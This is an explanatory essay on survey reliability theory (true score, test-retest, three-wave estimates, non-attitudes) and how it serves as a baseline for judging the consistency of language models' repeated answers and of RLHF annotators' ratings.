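# Survey Methods and Test-Retest Reliability as Baselines for Language Model Consistency

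## What it means for an answer to be reliable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not always give the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. People also change their answers, though critics often take inconsistency in models as a sign that they have no settled knowledge or views. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists and survey researchers have measured how often people's answers change. They developed a theory of inconsistent answers and tools for measuring the inconsistency, and researchers now apply the same tools to language models.

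*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests, along with five model-written paraphrases of each question. On average, roughly 70 to 85% of the questions drew the same answer across the original and its paraphrases. A rate of 85% would be unacceptable for a pocket calculator, but it might be impressive for a person answering questions about politics. We can't tell whether it is good for a language model without a human baseline, meaning the score people get on the same items under the same scoring rule.

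The scoring rule matters more than it may seem. Suppose a model has a 97.3% chance of giving its usual answer to any one version of a question, independently of the others. It will then give that answer to all six versions about 85% of the time. One researcher could report 97% and another 85% from the same data. (Real questions are not all equally shaky, so the sum is only rough.)

### True score and error

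In classical test theory, the standard account, an answer depends partly on the respondent and partly on the occasion. The observed answer X is the sum of a true score T and an error E (X = T + E). *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey that asks the same person twice how many hours of television they watched per day last week. The correct answer is 3 both times, but the person says 2 the first time and 4 the second because of poor recall or rounding.

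The true score, T, is the average answer a respondent would give over endless independent repetitions of the question. Nobody can run those repetitions on a person, because people remember, learn and get tired. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) describes how Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick dealt with this in their 1968 textbook by borrowing a story from Paul Lazarsfeld. *Measuring the Mind* (2005) ranks the textbook as arguably the most influential work on psychological measurement. In the story, an interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, "washes his brains" so that he forgets the question, then asks again, many times over. Mr. Brown is unsure how he feels, so his answer varies between yes and no. His true score is the proportion of times he says yes.

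Asking a person the same question repeatedly, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts, is an acknowledged fiction. Researchers can come close to doing this with a language model. A new session carries over nothing from the last one, provided the researcher has switched off any memory feature, and the researcher can open as many sessions as the budget allows.

The name "true score" is misleading, because the score can be wrong. If the television watcher always forgets the hour before breakfast, every answer is an hour too low, and so is the average of the answers. The mistake is therefore included in T and not in E, as is any other mistake the watcher makes in every answer.

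### Reliability as a share of variation

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between respondents rather than from random error. It equals Var(T)/Var(X), where Var is the variance, T is the true score and X is the observed score. Because the error E is unrelated to the true score, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E).

Suppose four people actually watch 1, 3, 5 and 7 hours of television a day, so the variance of their true scores is 5. If each answer is off by exactly one hour, up or down with equal chance, the error variance is 1 and reliability is 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. Now suppose the true values are 3, 3, 5 and 5, with errors of the same size. The variance of the true scores is only 1, so reliability drops to 0.5. It drops because these respondents differ less from one another, so the same errors make up a larger share of the variance in their answers.

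The coefficient also differs from percent agreement, the share of questions that get the identical answer both times. In both groups, a person asked twice gives the same number only half the time. A real data set shows a similar gap. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions as many different personas, which are written descriptions of people for the model to imitate. The intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that lies between respondents rather than between one respondent's repeated answers, averaged 0.825 across 15 outcomes. Yet only 70.5% of repeated pairs of the same answers were identical, and all three runs agreed only 57.9% of the time.

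Var(T) measures how much true scores vary across respondents, but one model answering one question has only one true score. Researchers therefore have to supply the variation by giving a model many personas, comparing many models, or treating the questions as the things that differ. These choices lead to different coefficients. Percent agreement avoids this problem, but it includes agreement by chance, since answering a yes-or-no question by coin flip gives the same answer twice half the time.

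### Three ways to estimate it

We cannot observe T, so we cannot calculate Var(T) directly, but we can estimate it by measuring twice. The two answers are X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with T, the covariance of the two answers equals Var(T), because T is all they share. If the errors also have the same variance on both occasions, the correlation between the two sets of answers is Var(T)/Var(X), which is the reliability. To use this result, we still have to decide what counts as measuring twice.

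Researchers measure test-retest reliability by asking the same respondents the same question again. With people, this assumes that their opinions haven't changed and that they aren't simply recalling their earlier answers. A longer wait weakens memory but gives opinions more time to change. Re-running a model is easier, but it measures only the noise in generating the answer, whereas a human retest also picks up the effects of the occasion and real changes in the person. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) avoids the term "test-retest reliability" for this reason.

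Parallel-forms reliability is measured by asking two versions of a question that are meant to be equivalent, as in the paraphrase experiment of Lunardi and colleagues. If a paraphrase shifts the meaning a little, though, a changed answer can reflect careful reading rather than unreliability. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends that researchers also vary features that can't plausibly carry meaning, such as the option labels, using "1., 2." instead of "(A), (B)".

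Internal consistency is how closely the answers to different items on one scale, such as ten questions about anxiety, correlate with each other. It can be measured in one sitting, usually with Cronbach's alpha or McDonald's omega. A very high value can be a warning sign because, as Lin points out, a model may be making its answers fit together instead of responding to each item on its own.

These methods count different things as error, so a respondent can do well on one and badly on another. A model with its randomness turned off may give the same answer every time it gets the same question, but a different answer when the wording changes. Generalizability theory, which extends the classical model, estimates several such sources of variation together. Lin adds a check that has no counterpart in classical testing, namely whether scores hold up when the technical settings change or the company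 updates the model.

### Reliability without validity

Validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Language models provide extreme examples. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory. Five models returned the same number for every item, so they agreed equally with "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". They would appear highly reliable on a retest. The paraphrase study may contain similar cases. Four of its 34 models have identical accuracy, to two decimals, on all six tests, always between 22 and 27% on four-option questions. We would expect this pattern if each model always picked the same option number, though accuracy figures alone can't prove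 it. A model that did this would never change its answer when a question was reworded.

Meyer and colleagues add a term to the measurement model for response bias, a respondent's tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item is about. They attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models on the inventory to this bias, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. The classical model has no separate term for a steady bias, so the bias is counted in T with everything else that repeats, and it raises reliability.

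Validity also depends on how the scores are used. The 2014 revision of the American testing standards, as summarized by NISS (2015), requires evidence of validity for each use. A score that is valid for comparing two models may not be valid for predicting how either will behave.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. As Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, explain, the program can then draw a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. It adds the token to the text and starts over. When it samples, a setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite: each probability goes to the power of 1/temperature,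 and the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model puts 80% on "yes" and 20% on "no":

| Temperature | Chance of "yes" | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 89% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 67% | 56% |

The model and its leaning towards "yes" are the same in every row. Only the temperature differs, and the researcher sets it. People have no such setting, so any comparison between a human retest and a model retest depends partly on the temperature chosen. At temperature 0 a retest finds hardly any error, because the procedure has removed it. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) therefore samples at temperature 1, on the ground that reliability statistics mean something only if answers can vary. Even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), identical answers aren't guaranteed. Lin lists rounding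 differences in the hardware's arithmetic and unannounced model updates as reasons why outputs still change. Setting the temperature to 0 also leaves sensitivity to wording untested.

"The text so far" covers everything in the session: instructions, earlier questions, the model's earlier answers, and any reasoning it writes before replying. If a researcher asks a question twice in one session, the text so far includes the first answer when the model produces the second, so agreement may be little more than copying. In separate sessions, each answer starts from the same point, which is what Mr. Brown's brainwashing was meant to achieve.

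### Two uses of a human baseline

Researchers compare models with people for at least two purposes, and how to interpret the same number depends on the purpose. Lin distinguishes studies that treat a model as an "evaluation target" to describe the model itself from studies that treat it as a "human simulator" to reproduce what people would say.

Someone with the first purpose may want to know whether a model's answers are steady enough to count as reports of a belief. Human scores then serve as a reference for how much inconsistency is compatible with having beliefs. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) shows why the choice of reference matters, because it used a different standard for each of two tests. On alternate forms of three questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, the study compared the models' consistency with the spread found in people, and most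 models were acceptable. When it reversed the order of the answer options, the standard was a consistency close to 1, because order carries no meaning, and the models did badly.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) argues that contradictory behavior can't by itself rule out belief. Critics point out that models state one probability and bet on another, or choose differently under different framings, but people do all of this too. The paper treats belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, similar to a true score, that each answer reflects only noisily. It assumes that a model becomes more likely to act on a claim as z rises. The experiment put 16 different prompts to each model on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The method inferred z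 from some of a model's answers, then used z to predict the answers it had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

This test is more demanding than repetition, and probably should be. A model that gives "yes" a 51% probability will say "yes" every time under greedy decoding, so a repeated answer doesn't show that the model is confident in it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) argues that confidence is not enough either. A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. The paper scores a belief by the share of the model's other accepted or undecided claims under which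 the model would still hold it. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject tested, beliefs with lower scores shifted more under repeated user challenges than equally confident beliefs with higher scores.

For this purpose, being more stable than people is not a fault. A respondent has no reason to change an answer if nothing relevant has changed since the question was last asked, and does not need to be as forgetful as people are.

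A model that stands in for survey respondents has to reproduce the spread of human answers, including the errors, so its answers can vary too much or too little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the questionnaires those employees had answered. On repeated runs, 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded a human retest reference of 0.78, which would pass the standard for beliefs. But the models used too little of the answer scale. The typical spread within one respondent's answers was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for the employees, and a simple classifier could tell nearly every synthetic respondent from a real one.

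High repeatability doesn't show that a model's answers are right, either. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models each answered two survey items ten times for each of 340 real respondents. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one item to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash on the other, but they measure only how consistent a model's answers were across repetitions, not whether they matched the respondent's. GPT-5-mini's persona answers also varied only about 62% as much as those of matched people, so a researcher who used such data to decide how many people to interview would interview too few.

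## How stable people's answers are, and why they change

Most evidence about the stability of people's answers comes from panel surveys, in which interviewers ask the same people the same questions months or years apart. One panel of American voters, interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, started a debate that continues today. Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, found that on a typical policy question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

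Interviewers asked about familiar issues, such as whether the government should help towns build schools or make sure that everyone who wants a job can find one. Smith's review of the debate, *Nonattitudes* (1981), puts the correlations between one wave and the next at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Party loyalty was far steadier, and opinions on school desegregation were also steadier, though to a lesser degree.

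Converse had two reasons for thinking that people had not simply changed their minds. First, the national totals hardly moved, so millions of changes in one direction would have had to cancel out millions in the other. Second, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the 1958 answers should have predicted better.

### People with no opinion to report

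Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on the questions and answered anyway, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. His "black and white" model divides everyone into people whose opinions never change and people who answer at random. Under this model, if 13 in 20 people give the same answer twice on a question that splits the public evenly, only six of them have fixed opinions. The other seven are half of the 14 who answer at random, and they repeated themselves by chance.

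He tested the model on the question he thought most likely to fit it, which was whether private business, rather than the government, should take care of "things like electric power and housing". Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. Those who didn't switch are a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who happened to give the same random answer twice, in proportions that can be calculated from the model. The model predicted a correlation between 1958 and 1960 answers of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for everyone else. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

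That fit is remarkable, but it holds for only one of the eight questions. The other seven came fairly close, though Converse admitted they would probably fail a statistical test. He suggested that a small third group had really changed their minds on those issues.

Smith gathers independent evidence that people offer opinions they don't have. In a 1978 experiment in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, 4.7% of respondents said "don't know" when asked to rate themselves from liberal to conservative. When interviewers offered "don't know" as an option, 22.4% chose it. In a Gallup poll, 96% had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, but 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time and another 8% wrongly thought it was. The Gallup figures are weaker evidence than they look, since a person can sensibly want a balanced budget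 without following the deficit.

Smith also objects that Converse never settled what a non-attitude is. Converse's descriptions cover both people who have no idea what the question means and people who understand it but have never considered it, and who form a sincere view on the spot. Smith thinks there is a continuum between having an attitude and having none, and that a model with only two kinds of people obscures it.

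### Separating error from change

With three waves of interviews, researchers can estimate how much of the instability is random error and how much is real change. The sociologist David Heise published the standard method in 1969. It works because real change accumulates over time, whereas random error lowers a correlation by the same proportion whether the interviews are two years apart or four.

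Let ρ be the reliability of the question, which the method assumes is the same in every wave. Let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's true scores in waves 1 and 2, and s₂₃ the same for waves 2 and 3. If errors in different waves are unrelated, the observed correlations are:

r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

The last line needs one more assumption, that the true score in wave 1 is related to the true score in wave 3 only through wave 2. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stability terms and leaves the reliability:

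ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose a survey has three waves, and the correlation is 0.6 between neighbouring waves and 0.5 between the first and the last. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72. The stability of true scores is 0.6 / 0.72, or about 0.83, per interval and about 0.69 over the whole period. A researcher with only two waves would have the 0.6 correlation but could not separate reliability from stability.

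In Converse's panel, all three correlations were about equal. For the question on power and housing, the correlation between 1956 and 1958 was 0.24. If we use 0.24 for all three, the formula gives a reliability of 0.24 and a stability of exactly 1, which would mean that Americans' true scores on the question didn't change at all in four years.

A perfectly stable true score is consistent with Converse's account. If Mr. Brown tossed a coin at every interview, his true score would always be one half. We would therefore expect perfectly stable true scores both from people with settled opinions that the survey measured badly and from people with no opinions at all.

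### Vague questions

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, concluded that nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data came from the questions and not from the respondents. He built a model of survey answers that allows for vagueness in the questions and the answer options, estimated how much vagueness there was, and applied the estimates to the data. A vague question can produce inconsistent answers even from a person with firm views on public housing, who may be unsure what "things like electric power and housing" includes and interpret it differently each time.

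Converse had foreseen the objection. He replied that these were the issues as politicians actually argued about them, so trouble with the questions probably meant trouble following the politics. He also went back to the interviews to find people who had brought up a subject, such as race, without prompting. On the subjects they had raised themselves, their answers were nearly as stable as party loyalty. If the wording were hopeless, it should have been hopeless for them too. (A defender of Achen could answer that the same words are clearer to someone who follows the subject, which is true, but then the fault no longer lies in the question alone.)

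Converse's comparison with politicians was weaker. He supposed that 18 out of 20 members of Congress would hold the same position after two years, but he inferred this from their votes. As Smith points out, Converse had no panel of American politicians, and the questions he asked them often differed from those he asked the public. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) reports that later studies asked politicians and the public identical questions and found the politicians' answers much more stable.

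If vague wording makes answers unstable, averaging several questions on the same topic should help, because the quirks of each wording partly cancel out. In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this and reported that most people have stable policy opinions, at least within broad areas such as economics. Freeder and colleagues reproduced the effect in American and British panels, where the correlation between waves averaged 0.45 for single economic questions and 0.62 for four-question scales. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* also found high stability in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s after using a statistical model to remove measurement error.

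But averaging doesn't show where the noise came from, because it cancels random variation in the opinion as well as random variation caused by a badly worded question. It also changes what the researcher is measuring. A woman whose answer on government health insurance changes from one interview to the next may still lean left across four economic questions, which makes her average stable even though her answer on health insurance isn't. It also counts against Achen that a single question about party loyalty is as stable as a scale of 25 policy questions. Evidently, interviewers can get a steady answer with one question if people have a steady answer.

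### Conflicting considerations

Perhaps people have too many opinions on a question and not too few. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, start from a 1980 panel that asked Americans in January and again in June about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, when roughly 30% would have done so by chance. Their explanation has three parts:

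- Most people hold "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side, that conflict with each other.
- They answer by averaging over the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
- Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but recent thoughts have a better chance than old ones.

In a 1987 study, a teacher told an interviewer in May that government spending had to rise because education was in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because the government was too big, and didn't mention education. Neither answer was random, and there's no sign that the teacher misunderstood the question.

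Under the theory, if 80% of a person's considerations favour more spending and only one comes to mind per interview, the person will say "more" 80% of the time, and answers from two interviews will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The same calculation applies to a language model that puts 80% probability on "yes" and samples at temperature 1. If three considerations come to mind and the majority wins, the person says "more" about 90% of the time and two answers match about 81% of the time. People who think about an issue more should therefore give steadier answers, even if they are just as divided. Zaller and Feldman did find that the most politically aware people offered more remarks on government services than the least aware, an average of 4.7 compared with 2.3.

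To test the theory, interviewers questioned 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June, asking what went through their minds as they considered three policy questions. Half the sample explained their answers after giving them. The other half had to discuss each question before answering, and about three quarters of them showed some conflict on each issue. Zaller and Feldman then scored how one-sided each person's remarks were across both interviews. The theory implies that people whose remarks are evenly divided should give the same answer in both interviews 50% of the time, and people whose remarks all favor one side should do so 100% of the time.

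For the people who explained themselves afterwards, the figures on aid to Black Americans were 57% and 96%. But only seven of them were evenly divided, and the comparison is partly circular, because someone who changes sides and then justifies both answers will naturally give reasons for both sides. Discussing the question first reduces this problem, and the results were weaker for people who did so. Their figures were 57% and 88% on aid to Black Americans, and 54% and 73% on government services. Zaller and Feldman attribute the shortfall to mistakes in classifying the remarks, and their coders did disagree on 10 to 15% of cases.

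They also report that remarks from a single interview barely predicted who would change their answer. They take this to mean that people rarely notice their own conflict, because one line of thought crowds out the other, as it seems to have done for the teacher. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher can see the conflict only after the answer has changed. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* describes later evidence on whether ambivalent people have less stable opinions as mixed, and considers whether the effect depends on how certain they feel.

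### What well-informed people do differently

For decades, political scientists tried to determine whether people's answers change because of the questions or because their opinions are missing or conflicted. They compared people who know a lot about politics with people who know little, reasoning that both groups should waver about equally if the questions were the cause, and that the less informed should waver more if the opinions were. The results were inconclusive. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation on a four-item economic scale was 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth of respondents and 0.67 for the most knowledgeable fifth, a difference that both sides could reconcile with their explanations.

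Freeder and colleagues looked at whether people knew which party or candidate stood further to the left on each issue, and they argue that general knowledge was the wrong thing to measure. In the same panel, the correlation between interviews was 0.88 for people who got this right on all four issues both times, and 0.36 for people who got it right on none. The averages across all the four-item panels were 0.82 and 0.34.

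This result counts against the theory that vague questions explain nearly all the instability in people's answers. Both groups answered the same four questions, and the researchers averaged the answers in the same way, but averaging produced stable scores for only one group. The result doesn't support Converse's idea that some people answer at random, either. Pure guessing would give a stability of zero, and even people who couldn't place the candidates on a single issue scored above that. These people also had fairly stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools.

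The contrast between 0.34 and 0.82 overstates the difference. People who know where the parties stand also hold more extreme views on these scales, and that wider spread itself raises the correlation. Freeder and colleagues therefore also made comparisons within each person. The same respondent was still about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew the parties' positions on it.

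It is also unclear whether stable answers reflect opinions about policy or loyalty to a party. The pattern held mainly for people who agreed with their own party. Some of them may care about the issue and have chosen a party that shares their view. Others may work out their answer at each interview from their party's position, so their answers stay the same because their loyalty does. Freeder and colleagues take no position on this. They estimate that 20 to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. Converse's model implies a similar share, 30%, for a typical question.

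### Reliability by type of question

People are much more consistent about other things than about policy opinions. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016) estimated the reliability of 293 questions from GSS panels in which each person was interviewed three times. Reliability was above 0.85 for 62 questions, between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 71, and below 0.70 for the other 160. Factual questions about people's backgrounds and religion were generally the most reliable. Fifteen questions were below 0.40, most of them about discrimination and racial stereotypes.

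In a grant summary, the sociologist Duane Alwin says he had earlier estimated the reliability of more than 450 questions from six American panels. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* reports that his 2007 book, *Margins of Error*, gives average reliabilities of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for the rest. So for a typical question about an opinion or a feeling, about a third of the variation in people's answers is noise. The same article cites reliabilities of 0.68 to 0.74 for a question on life satisfaction in four countries.

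These figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. An earlier report, *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012), applied Alwin's version of the three-wave method to 265 questions from the 2006–2010 panel, and 62% of them were above 0.70. In the later study, which used more panels and additional statistical models, 45% were.

The three-wave method can also count real change as error. Suppose a man had a job in 2006, lost it by 2008 and found another by 2010. If he answered truthfully each time, his first and third answers would match and his second would differ, just as if the second had been a mistake. Hout and Hastings found lower reliability for questions on unemployment and working hours than for most questions about work, and they attribute this to the recession.

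Attitudes may behave similarly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey used 183 attitude and behaviour questions from the GSS panels to test whether people keep updating their views as they learn new things, or whether their dispositions settle early in life and then remain stable. The results were complicated but fitted settled dispositions better. If that's right, many of the changes in a panel are temporary, and people later return to their settled position.

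### Remembering the first answer

In a retest soon after the first interview, anyone who repeats a remembered answer will look perfectly reliable. Suppose a question would have a retest correlation of 0.6 if nobody remembered their first answer, but 30% of respondents repeat theirs from memory. If answers vary equally in both groups, the correlation rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72.

Answers tend to be more stable when interviews are closer together. Zaller and Feldman describe the change over their one-month gap as abnormally low, and Freeder and colleagues found more stability in a panel with less than four months between interviews than in most of their panels with longer gaps. Neither result shows how much of the difference is due to people remembering their earlier answers, because opinions also had less time to change. This uncertainty affects any human baseline with a short gap,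 such as the two-week retest of 1,052 Americans that Joon Sung Park and colleagues used to judge simulated respondents.

A third interview doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the worked example above, the correlations were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and reliability was 0.72. If memory raises the correlation between neighbouring waves to 0.65, but the first and last waves are too far apart for it to matter, the formula gives 0.65 × 0.65 / 0.5, or about 0.85. A small memory effect therefore makes a mediocre question look very good. It also lowers the estimated stability from 0.83 to 0.77, so the method overstates how much people's opinions changed.

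After two years, people are unlikely to remember a particular answer, but the first interview can still affect later ones. A person who had never thought about foreign aid may start to notice it in the news after an interviewer asks about it. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence that earlier interviews changed the answers to at least some GSS questions.

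### Non-attitudes in the data that train language models

The debate about non-attitudes also bears on how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators rate or compare a model's replies. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these judgments are non-attitudes. They say developers have worked hard on how to combine people's preferences without first checking that the ratings express real preferences.

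Their evidence comes from two public data sets. In PRISM, people scored replies from chatbots, and some scored almost the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of these repeated scores, or 20%, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

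Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and another 14 as "constructed preferences", views that people put together on the spot, much as Zaller and Feldman describe. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases were sampled because their scores disagreed, so these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. If an exchange offered nothing to have a preference about, such as a greeting, the disagreement counted as a non-attitude. Achen might have attributed that disagreement to the vagueness of being asked to score a greeting out of 100.

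In the other data set, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. In three pairs of prompts, the second prompt meant the same as the first but was worded differently. On these, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are too few to say how often this happens with other prompts.

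The inconsistency affected the overall results. The less consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent annotators might also remove those who tend to rate prompts as less harmful.

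Developers could treat inconsistency as a measure of how strong a preference is. If a person chooses reply A over reply B 75% of the time, a reward model can learn a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that it gives the wrong result when there is no preference to learn or when the choice depends on which reply came first. Carelessness might also explain the inconsistencies, but they report that these remained among people who passed attention checks. They also report that age, politics, personality and similar traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

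Researchers don't yet know whether dropping or discounting inconsistent ratings would produce a better reward model. For most preference data sets, they can't measure the inconsistency, because the same person rarely rates the same reply twice.

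## Asking a model the same question again

Survey researchers can rarely ask a person the same question even three times, but they can ask a language model twenty times in an afternoon. Several teams have compared models' repeated answers with human retests. Some found the models' answers far steadier than people's, and others found them much less steady. The findings differ partly because the studies tested different models, but the studies also used different settings, personas and coefficients.

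### What can change between identical requests

Most of the variation comes from sampling, but the probabilities that the program samples from can also change slightly. Computers round their sums, so the order of the additions can affect the total. A machine that kept only three digits would get 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it added from left to right, because rounding removes each 0.4. It would get 101 if it added the two small numbers first. A model's probabilities come from billions of sums, and the order of the additions can depend on what else the server is processing. These tiny differences hardly matter when the program samples, since a 50.01% chance of "yes" is practically the same as a 49.99% chance. Under greedy decoding, however, the program always takes the most probable token, so a tiny difference can change which token it picks when two are nearly tied. If the model writes out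 its reasoning first, one different word near the start can change the rest of the reasoning and the answer.

Providers can also update the model behind a name without telling anyone, so Lin advises researchers to record the version and date of every query. Models can become unavailable too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė couldn't run a follow-up prompt on four of their 37 models because the service they used had withdrawn the models or kept limiting requests.

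The researcher's own software can hide variation too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's program saves every answer so it can resume after a crash without paying for the same request twice. If they had repeated a request unchanged, the program could have returned the saved copy, and every model would have looked perfectly reliable. They avoided this by giving each repeat a new random seed, the number that starts the random draws.

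A model stays the same between two requests unless the provider changes it, and a new session contains no trace of the last one. Human answers drift partly because people's moods and opinions change, which has no equivalent in an unchanged model. People also remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are, and a model in a new session has no such memory. Comparisons between a model and a person are therefore biased in both directions, and it isn't obvious in advance which bias is larger.

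### How greedy decoding produces a reliability of 1

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question as 100 different personas. For 50 of them it puts 55% on "yes", and for the other 50 it puts 45% on "yes". It barely distinguishes the two groups and has hardly any leaning about either. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance of those probabilities across personas divided by the total variance of the answers. At temperature 1, that is 0.05² / 0.25, or 0.01. Lowering the temperature changes the result as follows:

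| Temperature | Chance of the favoured answer | Chance that two answers match | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

At temperature 0, the model's slight leanings turn into two solid camps of 50 personas, each of which gives the same answer however often anyone asks. A researcher who saw only the ICC could easily take this for a set of firm opinions. (The probabilities would show how weak the leanings are, but providers don't always disclose them.)

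Researchers can't always control the temperature. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to use 0.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports setting a temperature, and their software left the GPT-5 models at their default. Their reliability ranking therefore compares models run at different settings, which may account for some of the gaps between them.

Even a model's strong leaning can be wrong. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* repeated each request at temperature 0.2. On a question about whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the answers match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. But it predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

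### The same noise, different coefficients

Equally noisy answers give a lower coefficient when respondents differ less from one another, as in the earlier television example. With an error variance of 0.2, the ICC is 0.80 if the variance between respondents is 0.8, but only 0.50 if that variance is also 0.2.

Low variance in its predictions probably explains some of the poor results for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the vaccine study it scored 0.60 on the safety question, far below Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. But it predicted that all 340 respondents would agree or strongly agree, and its predictions had only about a quarter of the variance of the real answers. With so little difference between respondents, a modest amount of noise is enough to lower the coefficient.

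Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results for the same model fit this explanation. Its ICC was 0.67, compared with 0.89 for Gemini 3 Flash, yet both models had a rank correlation of 0.88 between runs across the 68 items. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's answers also shifted less than any other model's when the researchers changed the gender, job role or education in a persona's profile, so it seems to have given much the same answers for every persona.

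The respondents can also be models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, sending one item per request at temperature 1. They used one prompt that didn't specify who was answering and another that told the model to answer as a prototypical human. On some items, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, answers varied much less between models under the second prompt. If the run-to-run noise is the same under both prompts, a retest coefficient calculated across the 50 models would be lower for those items under the second prompt, even though no model had become less consistent.

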